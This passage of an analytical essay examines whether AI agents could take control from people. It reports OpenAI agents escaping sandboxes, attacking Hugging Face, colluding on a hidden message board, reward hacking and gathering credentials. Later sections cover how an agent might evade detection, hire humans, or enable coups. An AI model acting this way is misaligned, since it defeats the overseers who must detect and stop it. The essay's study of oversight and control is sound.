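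OpenAI published new rules for disclosing such incidents on 16 September, promising to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. It disclosed six incidents at once, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. A month later, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

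TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. A notice doesn't imply a break-in. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that models had in some cases used internet access "in unintended ways". The company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and had so far found nothing more severe than the Hugging Face attack.

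In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and made only 27 of those cases public. No court has tested the claim, and IBTimes UK points out that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

These counts can't simply be added up or read as a trend. One is of organisations and another is of losses of control, and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were all part of a single incident. OpenAI also searched much harder after July, so its total would have risen even if its agents had behaved no worse.

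At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, with 19 such actions in total. Somebody watching every run could probably cope with that. If the same rate held across 20,000 unwatched runs, about 1,600 would include at least one unsanctioned action, though the actions could range from trivial to serious.

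According to California's complaint, an OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had by then strengthened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until people intervened. If that is right, detection time had fallen from days to minutes, and most of the delay now came between detecting the problem and stopping the run. Two hours is a long time at the speed these systems work, since the agents in July had needed less than 13 hours to get from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several clusters.

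Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and evaluation of its most advanced models. California alleges that the pause lasted only five days, according to Infobae.

### Misaligned goals, poor security or loose talk of "rogue" machines

Some specialists see the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security failure. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The record supports this view. Responders knew in June that agents in a hacking test were using the package store as a message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise the board existed. The agents also relied on passwords and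 keys that people had left exposed on the internet, which any human intruder could have used.

Poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. An employee who finds the company vault open can report it, ignore it or go in. If she goes in, most people would want to know why, even if they also wanted the vault better secured.

Others therefore see misaligned goals as the main problem. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats the incident as one of the clearest real warnings yet of capable agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. OpenAI similarly blamed alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

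The best evidence for this is the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The agents had been told to use only the intended method, but one wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, yet would still serve the goal. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, partly because of a general inclination to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

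OpenAI also found a likely source in training. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and the training then rewarded it. Unauthorised messages between agents also rose during such a run. This fits the previous section's account of faulty rewards better than the idea that the model developed a grand ambition of its own.

The incident also bears on instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted roughly this behavior, and it appeared in agents whose original aim was only to pass a test. But the agents sought only enough power to fool a scorer. OpenAI had also trained this model to cooperate with other agents, so part of the behavior may be a learned habit rather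 than a conclusion that any intelligent agent would reach.

A third group objects to the language, because "rogue" suggests a machine that has turned against its makers. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Later evidence partly supports him. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that planned to tamper with their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human overseers.

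Fortune went further and claimed that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The chains of thought published a month later contradict this, at least for many of the agents. The lack of malice isn't very reassuring either, as Bostrom's example of the agent calculating π suggests.

The security reading and the misalignment reading can both be true. A secure sandbox would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, and agents with better goals would not have exploited an insecure one. It is still unknown how far the agents would have gone. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether agents would have been willing to do worse under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation.

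### What this means for benwr's second step

Neither of benwr's conditions fully held in July 2026. The agents' goals led them to harm other people's property, OpenAI misjudged what they could do, and the limits it had placed on them failed. But people shut the agents down within days of noticing them, and humanity has plainly not lost control to AI agents.

This doesn't refute step 2, which is only about strategically superhuman agents. These agents were skilled intruders but poor strategists. They spent days on an attack that couldn't raise their scores, because they never found out that their theory of the scorer was wrong. They also had no resources of their own, since they ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could turn them off.

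So people kept control mainly because of what the agents couldn't do, and much less because of the limits people had set. This is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on condition (b), since the agents' weakness is the one protection that developers are working to remove. The UN panel similarly notes that stopping this activity doesn't demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable agents, though it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

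The case also gives some support to the view that people can learn in time. OpenAI found and repaired many flaws because agents of modest ability had exploited them first. If agents improve gradually, people can use each failure to strengthen the limits before a more dangerous agent tests them. This depends on people acting on warnings and on future agents failing as visibly as these did. In 2026 OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. An agent that took control of the same systems, but avoided overloading them and waited, would have given OpenAI much less to notice.

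Developers can also decline to release a model. In September, according to press reports, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model after internal tests. But withholding a model protects only people outside the company's laboratory, and the main model in the July attack was never intended for release.

### Stopping an agent by law

Legal limits work indirectly, by giving people a duty or a right to stop an agent. The most explicit is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids, so that people can oversee them, override their output and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

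The duty in Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenAI's internal hacking test of a research model, even if it had been in force and the test had been run in Europe.

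Two members of the US Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. A second bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The second bill might have mattered more in July, because OpenAI could already shut its agents down but didn't know it needed to.

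The US government can already stop some uses of a model quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. The order was binding under export-control law, but it restricted who could use the models and did not limit what agents do inside the company that built them.

Courts can act after the fact. California is asking for an order requiring OpenAI to remove the danger, and for penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation the state proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The order would matter far more, because ignoring it would bring much heavier consequences. So far California has only made allegations, and OpenAI has no new duty unless the court imposes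 one.

State lawmakers have also applied pressure. The sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which adds no requirements to those laws.

Voluntary promises have brought some changes. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. In November it gave four organisations that study AI models, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training in which the July model picked up its habits. Outside assessors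 may notice problems that a company's own staff have explained away. But no court can enforce the Accord, and access to a company's systems doesn't give assessors the power to halt them.

International rules are weaker still. In April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* reported that no concrete international agreements on these risks existed. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which followed in September, is an appeal, not a treaty. It may persuade governments and companies to act, but it gives nobody the legal power to stop an agent.

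## How people come to serve decisions they do not make

People could go from players to pawns in two ways. In the first, a company has the right to stop its AI agents but feels unable to because its competitors won't stop theirs. This doesn't require an agent that outwits anybody. In the second, which is closer to what benwr describes in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an agent makes the decisions and pays or persuades people to do the physical work. In step 3 of the argument, benwr predicts that people will end up serving decisions they don't make, but doesn't explain how either route would lead there.

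### The cost of keeping a person in charge

Suppose two online retailers use AI agents to set prices and order stock, and each has a manager who approves every change. An agent can propose 1,000 changes an hour, while a manager can properly check about 30. A firm can hire dozens more managers, let most proposals wait, or let the agent act without approval. The last option is the cheapest and fastest, so the first firm to choose it can undercut the other. The table shows invented figures for each firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars.

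| | B keeps its manager | B lets the agent decide |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its manager | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 14 |
| A lets the agent decide | A 14, B 2 | A 7, B 7 |

Firm A earns more by replacing its manager with an AI agent, whatever firm B does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if B keeps its manager, and 7 instead of 2 if B doesn't. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms remove their managers and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. They earn less because speed is no advantage once both firms have it, and nobody is left to catch the agents' mistakes. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

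Better agents might remove the dilemma. If both firms could make 12 without managers, their owners would have nothing to regret. People would lose their say over prices just as quickly, but few besides the managers would have reason to complain.

A government could change the result by fining firms that remove their managers. In the table, if the fine is more than $5 million, each firm does better by keeping its manager, whatever the other firm does. If the fine is between $4 million and $5 million, each firm does best by copying the other, so they might both keep their managers or both remove them.

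Financial traders have already handed some of their decisions to software. An opinion article on NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, describes how people once made each trade themselves, then wrote rules for programs to follow, and now use systems whose reasons for trading they may not fully understand. A firm could go back to human traders, but if it did so alone, it would presumably lose to faster rivals.

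The pressure exists only where AI does the job well enough, though. The AI agent Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Some of that is the normal cost of opening a shop, but the shop had still not made a profit, and a rival with a human manager would have no reason to replace her with an AI agent.

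Nobody can fine a great power for delegating too much. RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied the same game to the United States and China, which may each race to build AGI for fear that the other will get there first. Cooperation becomes possible if both governments decide that the risks of racing outweigh the advantage of winning. They would have to believe that the 14 in the table should be much smaller.

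In war, the pressure to decide quickly is greater still. *AI as Strategist* describes experiments that pointed to a future in which AI agents trade dozens of strategic moves a day and human leaders become "helpless observers". The experiments involved only a few models and scenarios, and the paper describes its evidence as anecdotal.

### How a deciding group loses its say

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose their say in a group's decisions. In disenfranchisement, a term they use more narrowly than Bales does, fewer people take part because a firm or government automates their roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. In agenda control, people still make every decision, but AI systems choose which options they see.

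Moon and Boudreaux take their model from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

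On a board of five people that votes by majority, any three members can decide a vote, so there are ten groups of three that can do so. If the company removes two people and leaves their seats empty, any two of the remaining three can decide. If it gives the two seats to AI systems instead, a decision still takes three votes, and only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people. People still have a majority, but they can outvote the AI systems only when all three agree. If the AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, they need only one person's vote for a majority.

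Agenda control doesn't show up in a vote count. In a standard example from social choice theory, three directors rank three plans as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | A | B | C |
| Director 2 | B | C | A |
| Director 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people choose among options A, B and C by voting on two at a time, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining option. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An AI assistant schedules the votes. A wins if the first vote is between B and C, B wins if it is between A and C, and C wins if it is between A and B. The assistant can therefore bring about any of the three results, even though only people vote and they all vote honestly.

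In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. Some companies advertise something similar as an advantage. Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the military, promises in a paper that agents will "deliver every option" far faster than present command structures can. A commander who picked one of those options would formally have made the decision, but the staff wouldn't have had time to check what the agents left out.

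Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A jury that must be unanimous also fits this description, since the twelve jurors together are the only coalition that can reach a verdict. A single coalition is therefore alarming only if most or all people are outside it.

Boudreaux suggests watching for warning signs in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. Override rates are hard to interpret, because people may rarely override a system either because its advice is excellent or because they have stopped reading it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends testing whether people notice a planted error. If a hospital slipped 20 bad recommendations in among 1,000, doctors who caught 18 would clearly still be deciding,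 while doctors who caught two would mostly be signing off on the system's decisions.

Delegation can also give people more control over their lives. Boudreaux says AI lets him write apps and simulations that he could never have built before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) doesn't count dependence or temporary delegation as disempowerment, only the permanent loss of people's ability to revise the arrangements. By that standard, the two retailers remain players as long as they can bring their managers back. Boudreaux expects that to get harder as people lose the necessary skills and AI becomes costly to remove. In the payoff table, the first firm to bring back its manager also sees its profit fall from 7 to 2.

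### People as an agent's hands

An agent that needs a Rubik's Cube solved, as in benwr's example, could already try to hire someone on RentAHuman, the marketplace for such jobs. In one early listing, an AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign that said an AI had paid them to hold it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a gimmick.

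Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings visible on the site on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 were posted through channels built for software rather than through the website, although a person may have been behind any of them. The median pay was $25. The site's homepage listed 12,049 "bounties", which matches the number of places for workers in those 303 listings. A single listing could offer 500 places for a task such as liking a social media post. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job advertisements was therefore probably a count of places.

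YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 tasks listed on 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of them. Accounts labelled as human had posted 676 of the 779 tasks, and accounts labelled as agents or bots had posted 72. The labels come from users or the platforms and don't show who supervised a task, but they suggest that most customers on this market meant for agents are people.

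Even when an agent does the hiring, it usually works for a company or developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). That company or developer has presumably set the goal and can switch the agent off. The site can take a listing down, and the worker can decline the job.

Andon Labs set Luna's goal at Andon Market, which was to open a shop and make a profit. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna did little of this unaided, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Months later, Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and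 carried it out.

Andon Labs could also have stopped it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the company when Luna breaks its rules, and the company's promise to step in if Luna does anything illegal or unethical. Luna wasn't a harsh boss. In July an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue". The shop's workers take their daily instructions from software, but they ultimately serve Andon Labs' decisions.

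Software directs far more people in ride-hailing and food delivery, where it assigns jobs, sets pay and scores workers. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Most of these programs are much simpler than the agents benwr has in mind. For *Working with Machines* (2015), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride, and those who turned down too many could lose their accounts. Only the companies could set the goals and rewrite the software, and they could do so whenever they liked. Drivers found it hard even to learn why the program had treated them as it did.

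In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed some drivers through automated decisions, with little more than symbolic human review. A 2024 European Union directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and gives member countries until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. The Amsterdam case shows how a firm could nominally comply with such a rule by employing someone to approve whatever the software recommends.

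In all these cases, people carry out instructions from software, but other people set the software's goals and can stop it. None is yet an example of what step 3 predicts, but they show that an agent can get physical work done without a body or much strategic skill.

### Whether people could refuse

An AI agent that needs people to act for it depends on their willingness to do so. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, made this argument about rulers in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He held that rulers have little power of their own because they rely on other people for soldiers, clerks, skills and money, and that they lose power when enough of those people stop obeying.

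One of Sharp's cases is the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, when right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers held a general strike, many officials refused to carry out the new government's orders, and the putsch collapsed within days.

An agent without a body depends on others even more than Kapp did. If Luna's staff stayed at home, the shop would have to close. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Time, as quoted by NDTV, that AI systems "will be bottlenecked by physical labour". If people can halt an agent's plans by staying at home, they still help decide the outcome, so it seems wrong to call them pawns.

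But the officials in Berlin knew whose orders they were refusing. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of 303 RentAHuman listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that had come through software channels. Workers see the task but not its larger purpose. The lack of information is also one-sided, since nearly a third of the tasks that YeckehZaare studied required workers to prove their identity.

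People have worked this way before. During the Second World War, tens of thousands worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and most of them didn't know they were helping to make an atomic bomb. Some might have refused if they had known, but an employer who divides a project into small enough steps doesn't have to find out whether workers object to its purpose.

Refusal also does little if somebody else will take the job. In RentAHuman's first weeks, more than 160,000 people had signed up and only 81 agents were posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*, which took both numbers from the site. That is about 2,000 people per agent. The median listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's data had 29 applications. Suppose a task is objectionable enough that each of 29 applicants would independently refuse it with probability 0.9. The probability that at least one accepts is

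1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

So even when nine people in ten have scruples, the agent nearly always finds someone.

Workers can do better by acting together. In 2019 WJLA, a Washington television station, reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps at the same time. The apparent shortage of drivers caused the software to raise fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. In Italy, unions took the food delivery company Deliveroo to court over a program that lowered the ranking of couriers who missed a booked shift, even if they were ill or on strike. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that this was discrimination.

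Those drivers waited in the same place and could talk to each other, and the couriers had unions. People in different cities who each do one errand for an unknown customer have no shared meeting place and no union. An agent could also talk to each of them privately at the same time, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that it would be good at changing their minds.

Refusal by people in a few key positions may work better than a boycott, which thousands of errand runners can't easily agree on. An agent needs somebody to process its payments, rent it premises and run its computers. One payment company can freeze an agent's account, and RentAHuman could ban the agent from its site. The staff who do this need to know that an agent is behind the account and that it is doing harm. If the payment company has handed its fraud checks to an AI system because its competitors did, as in the first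 route, the people who could have stopped the agent are no longer there.

### When plotters no longer need cooperation

Sharp's check disappears if a ruler can replace the people who refuse. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI to do what would once have required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and experts. With enough capable AI systems, Kapp could have kept the ministries running through the strike.

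Davidson and colleagues describe three sources of risk. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build a system could give it a loyalty that stays hidden while other people rely on it. And a few people at an AI company or in a government could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

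No coup of this kind has happened. The argument also depends on AI systems that can reliably do the work of officials and officers and, for many coups, on machines that can fight. Because the plotters are human, a successful coup would leave a few people as players and many as pawns, which differs from what benwr predicts. But the need for human cooperation protects people from an AI agent in the same way it protects them from a dictator, and an agent with its own aims would benefit just as much from an army that never refuses.

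As one defence, Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and that auditors search the systems for secret loyalties. Such training seems to conflict with keeping AI under control, because a system that rejects some orders as illegitimate will sometimes disobey the people in charge of it.

An AI system can refuse to act without resisting shutdown, so refusal conflicts less with human control than it seems to. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd can still hand over his rifle when his commander relieves him of duty. But the commander can then look for a more obedient soldier, and a plotter could likewise switch off the AI system and install one that obeys. Built-in refusal therefore protects people only if no small group can train and install a replacement by itself.

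## Machines that could replace human hands

Strikes, frozen accounts and refused orders work only while an agent needs people's cooperation. Step 4 of the argument covers the point when it no longer does. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr says this comes "when our replacement actuators have been built". An agent that relied on robots would need more than a single invention, such as a humanoid robot with good hands. Robots break, so it would also need a way to repair and replace them.

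An AI agent can do without people only if machines can make and repair every part they need, including the parts of the machines that make those parts. If the motor in a robot's elbow burns out, for example, another robot has to fit a new one. If there are no spares, machines have to make a motor from copper, steel and magnets, and other machines have to mine and refine the ores. All these machines need electricity and computer chips, and they wear out too.

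A closed chain of machines also has to replace its robots as fast as they wear out. If a robot breaks down every 1,000 hours and other robots can fix nine faults in ten, it lasts 10,000 hours on average, or a little over a year of continuous work, and the chain has to build its replacement within that time. People may not notice this limit while they are still repairing the faults that robots can't.

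### Chips and power lines

A modern chip factory needs few people to move its products. Carriers on overhead rails take silicon wafers from machine to machine, through hundreds of steps over several months. The most important workers are the engineers who install the machines and work out why one has drifted slightly from its settings.

Replacing the machines is harder still. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and its mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. An agent that controlled every chip factory in Taiwan would still depend on people in both countries to replace these machines.

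Manuals don't capture all the skill involved in installing chipmaking equipment. In 2023 TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, postponed production at its first Arizona factory by a year because it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. An AI agent might learn faster than a person, because it could study the records of thousands of machines at once. But those records don't include what a technician feels while tightening a fitting, unless a sensor measures it.

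Software already does much of the work of matching electricity supply to demand, but people repair the grid. After Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States in 2012, utilities brought in tens of thousands of workers to clear trees, replace poles and reconnect lines. Such repairs are difficult for robots because every job is a little different and much of the work is outdoors in bad weather. Large transformers are also hard to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tons, utilities may wait years for one, and skilled workers still do much of the winding by hand.

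An agent could avoid part of the grid problem by putting gas turbines or solar panels next to its data centres, since it wouldn't have to supply a whole country. It would still need chips, but it could stockpile them. Storms would black out parts of an unrepaired grid within weeks, whereas a data centre could run for years on the chips it already has.

### What robots do now

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the usual count of robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. Most are mechanical arms that repeat a narrow job. Of the new ones, 59 per cent move materials or tend other machines and 16 per cent weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global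 industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at just over 22,000 for the first half of the year. By the end of September, the firm's count had passed 38,000, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted only 19,100 in the first half. The total depends partly on what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects to counting robots with a human-looking torso on wheels, which its competitor AgiBot sells.

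The two firms seem to disagree more seriously about what the robots are for. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figures as 33.6 per cent for entertainment, 27 per cent for research and producing data, 19 per cent for guiding visitors, 12.8 per cent for manufacturing and 4.9 per cent for logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Both could be right if "commercial" includes entertainment, because Counterpoint's shares for everything except research and data add up to 70 per cent. On Counterpoint's figures, only about 2,800 humanoids went into manufacturing in six months, while factories were installing about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

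The robot maker AgiBot says it has built 20,000 robots and that its sales show it can "deploy them effectively", according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). But production and sales figures don't measure how much useful work the robots do. Agility Robotics has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its American factory. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate actual output at between 150 and 500 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI.

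The evidence on dexterity and reliability is less favourable. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) describes most uses of humanoids as specialised and often dependent on a remote human operator. Carmakers are testing humanoids in their factories, usually a few at a time but sometimes dozens, according to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026). In December, Counterpoint still considered humanoids in factories and warehouses to be at the proof-of-concept stage. It also noted that shops, with their long hours and constantly changing stock, expose faults that laboratory tests miss.

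A robot can be reliable enough to sell long before it can work without people. A robot that does one task a minute and succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time fails about seven times a day. If a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, one person on duty can look after 40 robots, which most factory owners would be happy with. But 10 million such robots would need 250,000 people on duty day and night, and if those people stopped working, most of the robots would be stuck within hours.

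### Ten doublings

Growing from 5 million robots to 5 billion, roughly the number of people of working age, takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the stock keeps growing at 9 per cent a year, this takes

ln(1,000) / ln(1.09) ≈ 80 years

If it doubles every year, it takes ten years. The present trend doesn't point to yearly doubling. IFR forecasts that installations will grow about 7 per cent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

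This calculation counts each robot as one worker, which overstates the work some robots can do and understates the work others could do. An arm that welds car doors can't repair a pump, but a robot as capable as a person could work up to 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as long as a full-time employee. The calculation also leaves out electricity. At about one kilowatt each, 5 billion robots working continuously would use more than the whole world now generates.

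The target of 5 billion is also far too high for step 4. To do without people, an agent would need only enough machines to keep its own chain running. It wouldn't have to replace hairdressers, teachers or most farmers.

| Robots needed | Doublings from 5 million | At 9 per cent a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 3.3 | 27 years | 3.3 years |
| 500 million | 6.6 | 53 years | 6.6 years |
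| 5 billion | 10 | 80 years | 10 years |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The smallest closed chain may depend less on the number of robots than on how many different things they can make. For example, an agent that needed a new mirror for a lithography machine could not make one with welding arms, even if it had fifty million of them.

### How an industrial explosion would start

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could speed up physical production before good robots exist. AI systems would first direct ordinary workers, giving them expert instructions on the job. Andon Market does this on a tiny scale. The extra output would pay for robots and factories, and robots would later build more robots. People would therefore help build the machines that replace them, and would probably be well paid for it.

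The most detailed figures come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that AI able to do all the cognitive work people do could also operate machinery. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so crude mechanical hands can do skilled work when something competent controls them. On this view, it is encouraging that people often operate humanoid robots remotely, because it suggests that robots mainly lack a good enough mind.

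Robots would then pay for themselves quickly. One that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Even a robot that did only a sixth as much per hour as a person would earn back its price in about eight months.

To find how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. With only one industry, the calculation would be

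growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) / cost of equipment

where every term is for $1 of yearly output. Suppose materials and energy cost 45 cents and replacing old equipment costs 10, which leaves 45 cents to invest. If the equipment to make another dollar's worth a year costs 75 cents, capacity grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. Compounded continuously, it doubles in about 14 months. Those figures are invented, but Binder's calculation for 402 American industries gives a similar result.

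Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, as there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If machines can also make the workers, that limit goes away. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates that correspond to the following doubling times, with factories running around the clock.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
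|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years |
| Plus spending on what people consume | 2.2 years |

The essay claims that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not significantly affect growth. In the series, however, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and the computing they need lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, which is still very fast.

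These rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction, and building such an economy takes longer. In the second part of the series, electricity production is the slowest important sector to expand. Under the most plausible assumptions, it takes four to five years to double for the first time and a little over two more to double again. The number of robots reaches tens of millions within the first few years.

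Denain and Rivière estimate humanoid robot production from the supply of parts. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint, and current output of the scarcest kinds would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. In that case, production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable to them, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These figures assume that people still run the factories and that robots don't yet build robots.

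### What could slow it down

Raw materials are probably not the main obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. One reader of the first part of the series replied that factories can turn coal or natural gas into oil.

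Energy is a bigger problem. If the economy ran entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage, its output would double in about 1.5 years instead of 0.9. The same reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply. That is hard to dispute, because nights last longer than four hours. Adding enough storage would slow growth further but probably wouldn't stop it.

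Construction time matters most at the start. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Even in the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

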